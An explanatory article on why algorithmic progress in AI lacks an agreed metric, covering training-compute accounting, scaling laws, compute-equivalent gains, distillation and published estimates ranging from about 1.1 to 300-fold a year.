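# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: why there is no agreed metric, and what evaluations would need in order to predict capability

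## What algorithmic progress means and who needs to measure it

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in artificial intelligence that more computing power does not explain. A developer can make a better model by using more computation to train it, or by getting more out of the same computation through better design, training procedures or data. Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls each year. At a factor of 3 a year, a result that takes nine units of computation today will take three next year and one the year after.

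In machine learning, the measure goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown trained a series of image classifiers to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in the field, and found that by 2019 this took 44 times less computation. They counted arithmetic operations regardless of cost, so cheaper chips don't affect the figure. The word "algorithmic" is slightly inaccurate, since most definitions include better data. *AI software progress*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, lists data quality alongside algorithms and training techniques, and Anson Ho, who writes for Epoch AI, prefers the term "software progress" for that reason.

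### Training, FLOP and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each point in an enormous body of text, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In post-training, developers train the model further, traditionally on far less material, such as example answers written by people or problems whose solutions a program can check and reward. The model gets most of its general knowledge from pre-training, and learns to follow instructions and work through problems in post-training.

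The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a simple way to estimate the total. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so computing a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

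C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) built at DeepMind and described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. They designed it to match the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. The approximation is less accurate for Gopher itself, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth too low.

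Researchers score the trained model by its loss or by its results on benchmarks. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over a stretch of text. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score such as the percentage correct. Loss falls smoothly as models improve, which makes it convenient for fitting curves, but benchmarks are closer to what people want models to do.

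A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects one of these scores to the resources that went into training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants that come out of the fit. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Both shrink as the developer spends more. E does not. It is the irreducible loss, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates with the entropy of natural text: people do not write predictably, so even a perfect predictor would often be surprised by the next word. If the developer always divides the budget sensibly between N and D, the formula reduces to one in compute alone, L = L₀ + aC^(−b), with L₀ as the irreducible part.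 *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits its training runs in this form.

Learning how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data was itself algorithmic progress. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and trained on more than four times as many tokens, beat Gopher on a large range of tests using about the same number of FLOP. The improvement came from the recipe, which is the usual word for the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters) and the other design choices behind a model.

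### Turning an improvement into compute

Benchmark points are a poor measure of how large an improvement is, because a one-point gain does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Hernandez and Brown give the example of accuracy rising from 94.99% to 99.99%, which is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes nearly every remaining error, while the second removes fewer than half. There is also no obvious way to convert points on a mathematics test into points on a translation test.

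Compute can serve as the common currency. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, but with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to do as well.
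4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose an old method needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 3 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. The new model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain, so it is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed. If the developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method, effective compute rises to 2.7 × 10²⁵, provided the gain is still 3 at that scale. The gain may change because some improvements are worth more at larger scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write it as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

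Because the two factors multiply, effective compute can grow extremely fast. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured for those years, which gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this the more speculative part of their work, which was reasonable because nobody could have checked it by training a 2012 design with millions of times more compute.

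The third of Davidson's steps has the same weakness whenever C′ is too much compute to try. The analyst then has to extrapolate the old method's scaling law beyond the runs it was fitted to, and such extrapolation is imperfect. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test in which the Chinchilla formula was fitted to small runs and used to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times the compute. Its predictions got worse as the gap widened. Small errors matter because the curves are so flat. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so cutting loss by 10% takes about eight times the compute. By the same formula, a 1% error in measuring the loss becomes an error of more than 20% in the compute-equivalent gain.

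### What compute leaves unexplained

Analysts measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capability improved, estimate how much of that improvement the extra compute should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The economist Robert Solow estimated technical progress in the 1950s in the same way, by subtracting the contributions of added capital and labour from growth in output. Economists call the remainder the Solow residual and still disagree about what it includes.

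*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the term "algorithmic progress" to productivity gains from AI. In its experiment, more than 500 professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, some unaided and the others with one of 13 AI models. Each year of newer models cut the time per task by about 8.3%. The paper attributes 4.8 percentage points of that to growth in training compute and the remaining 3.5 to algorithmic progress, in which it includes people getting better at using AI. But the compute effect was too noisy to distinguish from zero (p ≈ 0.31), and if it were zero, the full 8.3 points would count as algorithmic progress.

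The subtraction is easiest to see as an equation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. With all growth rates in logarithms,

growth of algorithms = (growth of time horizon ÷ γ) − growth of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon that comes with 1% more training compute. They estimate γ at about 0.45 from two families of models. In round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months then implies effective compute growing nearly 14-fold a year. If actual compute grew fourfold, algorithms get the credit for a factor of 3.4. Suppose, though, that compute really grew sixfold and the analyst did not know it: the right answer would have been 2.3. Or suppose γ is 0.40, well within the uncertainty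 of an estimate from two model families. Then the answer is 4.9. Nothing about the algorithms has changed in any of these cases.

Errors of this size are common. OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2, its 2019 language model, made through its training text, and the sources cited in Epoch AI's database give 12, 20 or 100. Training compute is proportional to the number of passes, so GPT-2's compute is uncertain by a factor of eight, as is any gain measured against it. Gundlach ran into this problem in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when he tried to explain why reproducing GPT-2 cost $672 in 2024, compared with roughly $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer FLOP, he had a factor of about 2.25 left to attribute to more efficient use of the chips, and he concluded that the true remainder could be anything from negligible to reasonably large.

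Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, distorts measurements in a different way. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho discusses, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Anyone who counts only the student's compute will record a more than thirtyfold gain, although the student could not have existed without the teacher. Other practices make progress look smaller than it is. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model takes less compute to run. This is a sound commercial decision, but the extra training compute appears in the residual as lost progress. On the capability side, tuning a model to a particular benchmark raises the measured gain whether or not the model improves at anything else.

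### Who needs the number

Forecasters need to measure algorithmic progress because compute may not keep growing as it has. Whitfill and colleagues project that if OpenAI's compute follows the company's own reported plans, which slow towards the end of the decade, AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as a simple extrapolation suggests. Their projection assumes that algorithmic progress needs compute for experiments and so slows down too. Those who model AI systems doing AI research need the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate how much research effort has achieved so far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, estimates that effective compute from pre-training is growing more than tenfold a year. In economics, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use the pace of algorithmic progress in *Measuring the AI Economy* to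 adjust their estimate of American AI production for quality, much as statisticians adjust for this year's computers being better than last year's.

Regulators need to know the rate of algorithmic progress because it affects how quickly their rules go out of date. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The article requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary, and names algorithmic improvements as a reason. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards training compute, along with pre-training. Companies also write such rules for themselves, sometimes on little evidence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing the risks of its models, contained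 a figure of 3 times a year for gains from post-training. The company called this an informal estimate and, Ho notes, gave no reasoning for it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) explains that if a compute threshold stays fixed while training becomes more efficient, developers can train dangerous models below it, and eventually on small clusters that no government monitors. Lowering the threshold can bring dangerous models back above it, but does little about the unmonitored clusters. Limiting compute would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2.

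### Estimates from 1.1 to 300

In February 2026 Ho surveyed the published estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, for Epoch AI's newsletter. Most of the central figures lay between 3 and 20 times a year, but with their error bars the estimates ran from about 1.1 to about 300. The two ends of that range have very different implications for a regulator. At 1.1 times a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would still take more than 10²³ FLOP in 2070, whereas at 300 times a year it would take only 10²³ FLOP in ten months.

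Ho mainly blames poor data. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, and benchmarks saturate (the best models reach the top of the scale) too quickly to show a long trend. The studies also differ in what they count. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) deliberately leaves out post-training, while some later estimates include part of it. Ho's best guess for all training was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he warned that he might give a different answer on another day.

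Even the middle guess, a gain of 10 times a year, is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate efficiency would have improved by a factor of about a million. DeepSeek-V3 has a newer form of attention, encodes the position of words differently, and uses only some of its parameters for each token. Otherwise the two designs are quite similar, and Ho could not see how changes like these would add up to a factor of a million.

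## Deciding what to count: performance level, resource and direction

A rate of algorithmic progress, such as 10 times a year, depends on four choices: a task, a level of performance on that task, a resource to count, and a direction in which to compare old methods with new ones. Researchers make these choices before they collect any data, often without saying so. Each choice can change the rate several-fold, and in extreme cases by a factor of thousands.

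### The task and the level of performance

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold fall in compute is an old result, but it shows the choices clearly. Their target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network hit the target when the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images to do this, while EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 4, at half the compute per pass. Over the seven years between the two designs, the compute requirement halved about every 16 months.

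Small details changed this result a lot. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) mattered even more. The public code behind most of the networks cut the rate abruptly, and many networks passed the target just after the first cut, at exactly the 31st pass. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

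By this measure, progress can even be negative. VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score, but it went on to score 87%, far above AlexNet's best.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how the answer changes with the target. They used a stricter score, the share of images for which the network's single best guess is right. AlexNet gets about 63%, and the best networks of 2021 got about 87% without extra training data. The right-hand column below gives the paper's halving times as yearly factors.

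| Accuracy target | Months for required compute to halve | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

Nobody believes the bottom row as a rate of progress. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to their data explains how such a number can arise:

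accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C rises with the logarithm of training compute, and D rises with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also rise with the calendar year, which represents algorithmic progress. Since σ(C) can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed σ(D), however much compute is used. With the paper's central estimates, a 2012 method trained on ImageNet's usual 1.28 million images can reach at most about 86% accuracy. It needs only moderate compute to reach 60%, so newer methods save only a moderate amount of compute at that level. At 88%, the saving has no upper limit, because the 2012 method can't reach that accuracy without more images.

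In their own estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target by taking the rate from the fitted formula as a whole. They got a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes this as averaging over the possible targets. But the method needs a lot of data and assumes a particular shape of curve, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

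Estimates for language models show the same sensitivity. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models on a single capability scale, sorted them into narrow bands and measured how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each band fell. The estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year. Much of that spread must be noise, because no band held more than 12 models, and the researchers themselves called the method quite unreliable.

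The choice of task affects the measured rate of progress as much as the choice of performance level does. Hernandez and Brown also found that the training compute needed fell 61-fold in three years for English-to-French translation, 8-fold in about one year for the board game Go, and 5-fold in two months for the video game Dota 2. They warned against comparing the Go and Dota figures with the others, because each was mostly the work of a single research group over a short time.

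Progress on any one of these tasks may overstate progress in general, because it includes both better ways of learning that help everywhere and improvements that exploit peculiarities of the task. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) also points out a selection effect: people write about the problems on which progress has been fast, and developers work hardest on whatever a benchmark measures. Her evidence on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, is consistent with this. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, and significantly faster in surveys whose authors chose the problems afterwards.

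Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the gain since AlexNet to techniques not specific to images, such as normalization and residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train. But they expected similar rates of progress only on tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which the field agreed that progress had been large. This condition comes close to selecting tasks because they have improved a lot.

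### Matching the past or matching the present

Suppose an analyst wants to measure progress between 2020 and 2024. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* separates two quantities that people often treat as one: the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, and the compute that 2024 methods save when matching 2020 results. The two are equal if the newer methods have the same advantage at every scale, but otherwise they can differ widely.

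In an invented example, an old method scores 20 points with 10²² FLOP and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A new method scores 25 points with the same compute and gains 15 points with every tenfold increase. In 2020, a developer ran the old method with 10²² FLOP and scored 20. In 2024, another developer ran the new method with 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 55.

- To score 20, the new method can give up 5 points, which is a third of a tenfold step. It needs 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so it saves a factor of 2.2.
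- To score 55, the old method has to gain 35 points, which is three and a half tenfold steps. It needs 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 32 times what the new method used.

Over four years, that is either 1.2 or 2.4 times a year for the same two methods, even with no measurement error. If the new method had also gained 10 points per tenfold step, the factor would have been 3.2 in both directions. Choosing a direction therefore means choosing a performance level, either the old method's best score or the new one's. Real methods differ in this way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress was perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but thousands-fold at the largest scales.

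Researchers can observe the saving directly by doing a small training run with a new method, but they usually have to estimate the extra compute by extrapolation. This is awkward for forecasters, who mostly care about large scales. To estimate effective compute, Hernandez and Brown applied a saving measured at AlexNet's performance level to training runs hundreds of thousands of times larger, where they thought the true gain was probably bigger.

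An analyst can also hold compute fixed and measure how much capability rises. This approach suits someone who wants to know what happens if compute stops growing. Ho and colleagues compared models with about the same training compute and found increases of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their capability scale, with a median around 0.4. On the same scale, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units.

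The order of comparison also matters when an analyst splits an improvement into shares. Erdil and Besiroglu divided the gain from one network to a later one between algorithms, compute and data. The share they assigned to algorithms depended on whether they swapped in the newer algorithms or the extra compute first, so they averaged over all possible orders, which game theory calls the Shapley value. This is a fair way to divide the gain, but it is still a convention. With this method, algorithms contributed 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which had far more training images.

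### Catching up with the frontier and moving it

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given compute budget. Aaron Scher's post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because people use the same published rates for both.

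Catch-up progress determines how soon others can build what only the leading developers can build today. Regulators who use compute thresholds and inspectors who look for hidden training runs need to know how fast it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same model would take only about 1,000 in 2024. But that rate comes from the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which leaves out post-training. Scher's best guess for catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, the model would take 25 chips in 2024, and inspections designed around clusters of 1,000 would miss it.

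Frontier progress determines how far the leading developers will get. It is the relevant quantity when asking what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and the amount of research grew much faster than the supply of chips. Measuring it requires estimating how well the old methods would have done with today's compute.

This is also why Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the work that made AlexNet possible. As a comparison, they suggested that simply scaling up DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, until it matched DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo needed. That number is a guess, and for some older methods the ratio would be too large to be meaningful. But they are right that the first system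 to do something new often reduces the compute needed by more than any later system that does the same thing more efficiently.

Catch-up is probably faster than frontier progress in most years, because once a strong model exists, developers can distil smaller ones from it, and competitors know that the result is possible and may know roughly how to get it. Distillation contributes little at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's 2026 survey, explains that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers match its capability with less compute, but doesn't let them exceed it with the same amount.

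Catch-up rates also overstate progress when the first model to reach a performance level used more compute than it needed. xAI released Grok 4 about a month before OpenAI released GPT-5, which performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold fall in a month gives a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, a year, which Ho and colleagues present as a warning. A month is too short for much new research, so most of the gap must have come from differences that already existed between the two companies.

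The comparison could go the other way, because better methods will help most at the frontier if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns there. Scher was not sure how quickly returns diminish on practical tasks, as opposed to loss. Since this is unresolved, a forecast of the frontier that uses a catch-up rate needs an argument for doing so.

### Which costs to include

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute for training or for inference (using the model after training). These two measures can give contradictory answers. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it costs more to use because the price per token is similar and it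 produces many more tokens while it reasons. Training compute used to be a reasonable proxy for total cost, as one of Scher's commenters observed, but with reasoning models it no longer is.

Even within training, most studies count only the final run. Hernandez and Brown did, and they acknowledged that this distorts the result in both directions. Some improvements make training more reliable, so developers waste fewer attempts, and counting only the final run understates that progress. The count overstates progress when a network comes from architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs, because it omits the compute used in the search. EfficientNet, the network at the end of the 44-fold trend, came from such a search, and the 44-fold figure does not include that compute. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded networks of this kind from their data.

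The same limit applies to a popular comparison in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 2.8 million hours of chip time, against 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. This elevenfold difference leaves out whatever chip time either company used on earlier experiments.

Counting dollars would include more of the costs, but also much that is unrelated to algorithms. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach one level of ImageNet accuracy fell 10-fold. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same level by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The 184-fold reduction includes the effects of cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip.

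Human labour is the largest omission. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) criticises existing measures of AI progress for ignoring it. The omission is understandable, because labour is hard to measure. Grace noted that even when a chess program is one person's project, it is hard to know how much time that person spends on it or how many of the ideas came from elsewhere. But private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion to $40 billion between 2012 and 2018, so a steady rate of progress over those years may have taken far more work in 2018 than in 2012.

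Distillation shows how much a measure of progress depends on which compute the analyst counts. In an invented example, a developer trains a teacher model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. The developer then trains a student with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using the teacher's predictions for those tokens as targets. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the teacher takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, more than three times the compute used to train the student. The example also assumes that, without a teacher, the developer would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to get a model as good as the student.

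| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10 |
| Also running the teacher | 5.2 × 10²³ | 2.3 |
| Also a twentieth of the teacher's training | 8.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.18 |

Anyone who counts all the resources used for the teacher against one student, instead of ignoring them, will report that efficiency got more than five times worse. The third row assumes that the developer makes 20 students from one teacher and divides those resources equally among them. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, describe the general rule that a one-off quantity of resources C, shared among n applications, adds C/n to each, so it matters less as n grows. The resources used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text that a model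 has written, should be counted and shared in the same way.

Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute in its own final run. Scher objects that this is unprincipled for catch-up progress, since strong models exist and developers use them to train others. He is right about catch-up, as long as the developer has access to a stronger model to train from, but the exclusion makes sense for frontier progress. Neither side can apply its rule cleanly, because companies seldom disclose distillation. When Ho and colleagues put the known distilled models back in, their central estimate fell only from about 6 to about 5 times a year, but the data may have included undisclosed ones all along.

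### A frontier instead of a number

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose giving up the single number. They list eight kinds of resource that an AI system may need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. A user who could put a price on all of them could combine them with performance into one measure of value,

U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

where ψ is performance, B is the benefit it brings, rₓ is the amount of resource x and Cₓ is what that amount costs the user. But prices differ between users. A large company may gladly accept a small speed-up that takes much more compute, while the same discovery is useless to a student with one chip. So they recommend plotting systems by performance and cost, and watching the Pareto frontier, which consists of the systems that no other system matches in every respect and beats in at least one. Progress is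 then any outward movement of the frontier.

They tried this on DeepMind's Go programs, with playing strength, compute and reliance on human players as the three dimensions. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the first AlphaGo, needed less compute and learned without human games, so the first AlphaGo dropped off the frontier. The method worked well for that comparison, but it also left AlphaZero off the frontier, although many people considered AlphaZero a breakthrough. AlphaZero's achievement was to learn chess and shogi as well as Go, and none of the three dimensions measured generality.

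The advantage of a plotted frontier over a rate is that readers can pick their own performance level and direction. Hernandez and Brown similarly advised looking at the whole curve of performance against compute when the ratio becomes extremely large, because the curve contains everything the ratio was meant to summarize. Someone worried about misuse can look at the low-compute end of the plot, where a powerful capability may be coming within reach of people with few resources.

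The approach also has drawbacks. It needs data that developers rarely publish. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at 20 systems for playing Atari games and found that none came with a description of the hardware. Each added dimension makes it harder for one system to beat another in every respect, so with enough dimensions nearly every system is on the frontier and counts as progress. The frontier includes only systems that somebody has built, so it can't show how an old method would have performed with more compute. Forecasters also can't use a frontier with several dimensions in an equation that takes a single growth rate.

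For training compute, a workable compromise would be to publish the curve and calculate any rate from it for a stated purpose. A chip inspector would need the fall in compute at a fixed capability, excluding the teacher model's training if the teacher is freely available. Someone forecasting the leading models would need the gain at the largest scale anyone has tried, including the teacher's compute.

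## Estimating the rate from published models

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from observational studies, in which researchers compare existing models using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its capability. In his 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho divides these studies into "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph". In the first, researchers fit an equation that connects compute, date and performance. In the second, they choose a level of performance and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time.

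### A scaling law with a date in it

The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this advantage grows exponentially. With a and d as the yearly growth rates and Y₀ as a reference year, the loss of a model released in year Y is

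L = E + A/(N·e^(a(Y−Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(d(Y−Y₀)))^β

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + d. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(a + d) years.

The researchers collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, all tested on passages from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Many papers left out the loss, the number of parameters or the amount of training data, so only 231 models were usable. The researchers then kept at most three models per paper, so that no single project would count too heavily, which removed about 50 more. They tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

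Ho and colleagues published their results twice in 2024, first as a preprint and later at NeurIPS, and gave wider intervals the second time. The right-hand column converts their halving times into yearly factors.

| Estimate | Months for required compute to halve | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9-fold (2.1 to 12) |
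| NeurIPS, all equations pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0-fold (1.4 to 133) |

The NeurIPS abstract rounds the last interval to between 2 and 22 months, which corresponds to a factor between 1.5 and 64 a year. This is the range Ho gives in his survey. Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 halves the top of the range, so the exact upper limit means little, and the researchers doubted the fastest rates. The interval also depends on the full dataset. When they removed all transformers (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), the central halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement was rising.

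The split between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is less stable than the total. Most of the gain seemed to come from using data better, but Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to using parameters better.

The estimated yearly rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain. No comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, probably because, as with Hernandez and Brown's extrapolation, nobody ran the old designs with that much compute. So the yearly rate is weak evidence of how a particular old design would perform at today's scale.

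### A line through the cheapest models

Drawing a line on a graph requires fewer assumptions. Scher did it in December 2025, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. His procedure was as follows:

1. Choose a score on the index and find the first model to reach it.
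2. Add each later model that reached the score with less training compute than every model before it.
3. Plot the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope is the yearly fall in the compute required.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

He used scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five. These are some of his results:

| Score | Fall in required compute per year | Models on the line | Release dates |
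|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70-fold | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 20 | 8.6-fold | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1-fold | 2 | August to September 2025 |

Scher combined the slopes by giving each score a subjective weight and averaging the logarithms, which gave a factor of 57 a year. The median was 16. Averaging the factors themselves with the same weights would have given about 3,600, nearly all of it from the row for a score of 45.

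That row starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth of the compute. As with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the short gap inflates the rate. Without Grok 3, the fall is still more than 3,000-fold a year, because all the models on the line came out within seven months of one another. The row for a score of 10 has only three models, and the yearly factor ranged from 1.2 to 10 million depending on which of them Scher left out. His most extreme result, 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year, included less certain compute estimates and came from three models released within about two months. He gave that score no weight.

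A critic in the comments argued that the headline number depended mainly on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had supposedly made up for poor efficiency with huge amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 57, with the median still at 16. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but still thought that a method whose results ranged from about 1 to 10¹⁶ could not be reliable. That seems a fair criticism of the weighted average, but the median is much more robust. Scher's and the critic's forecasts were also similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, had scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and the critic predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall.

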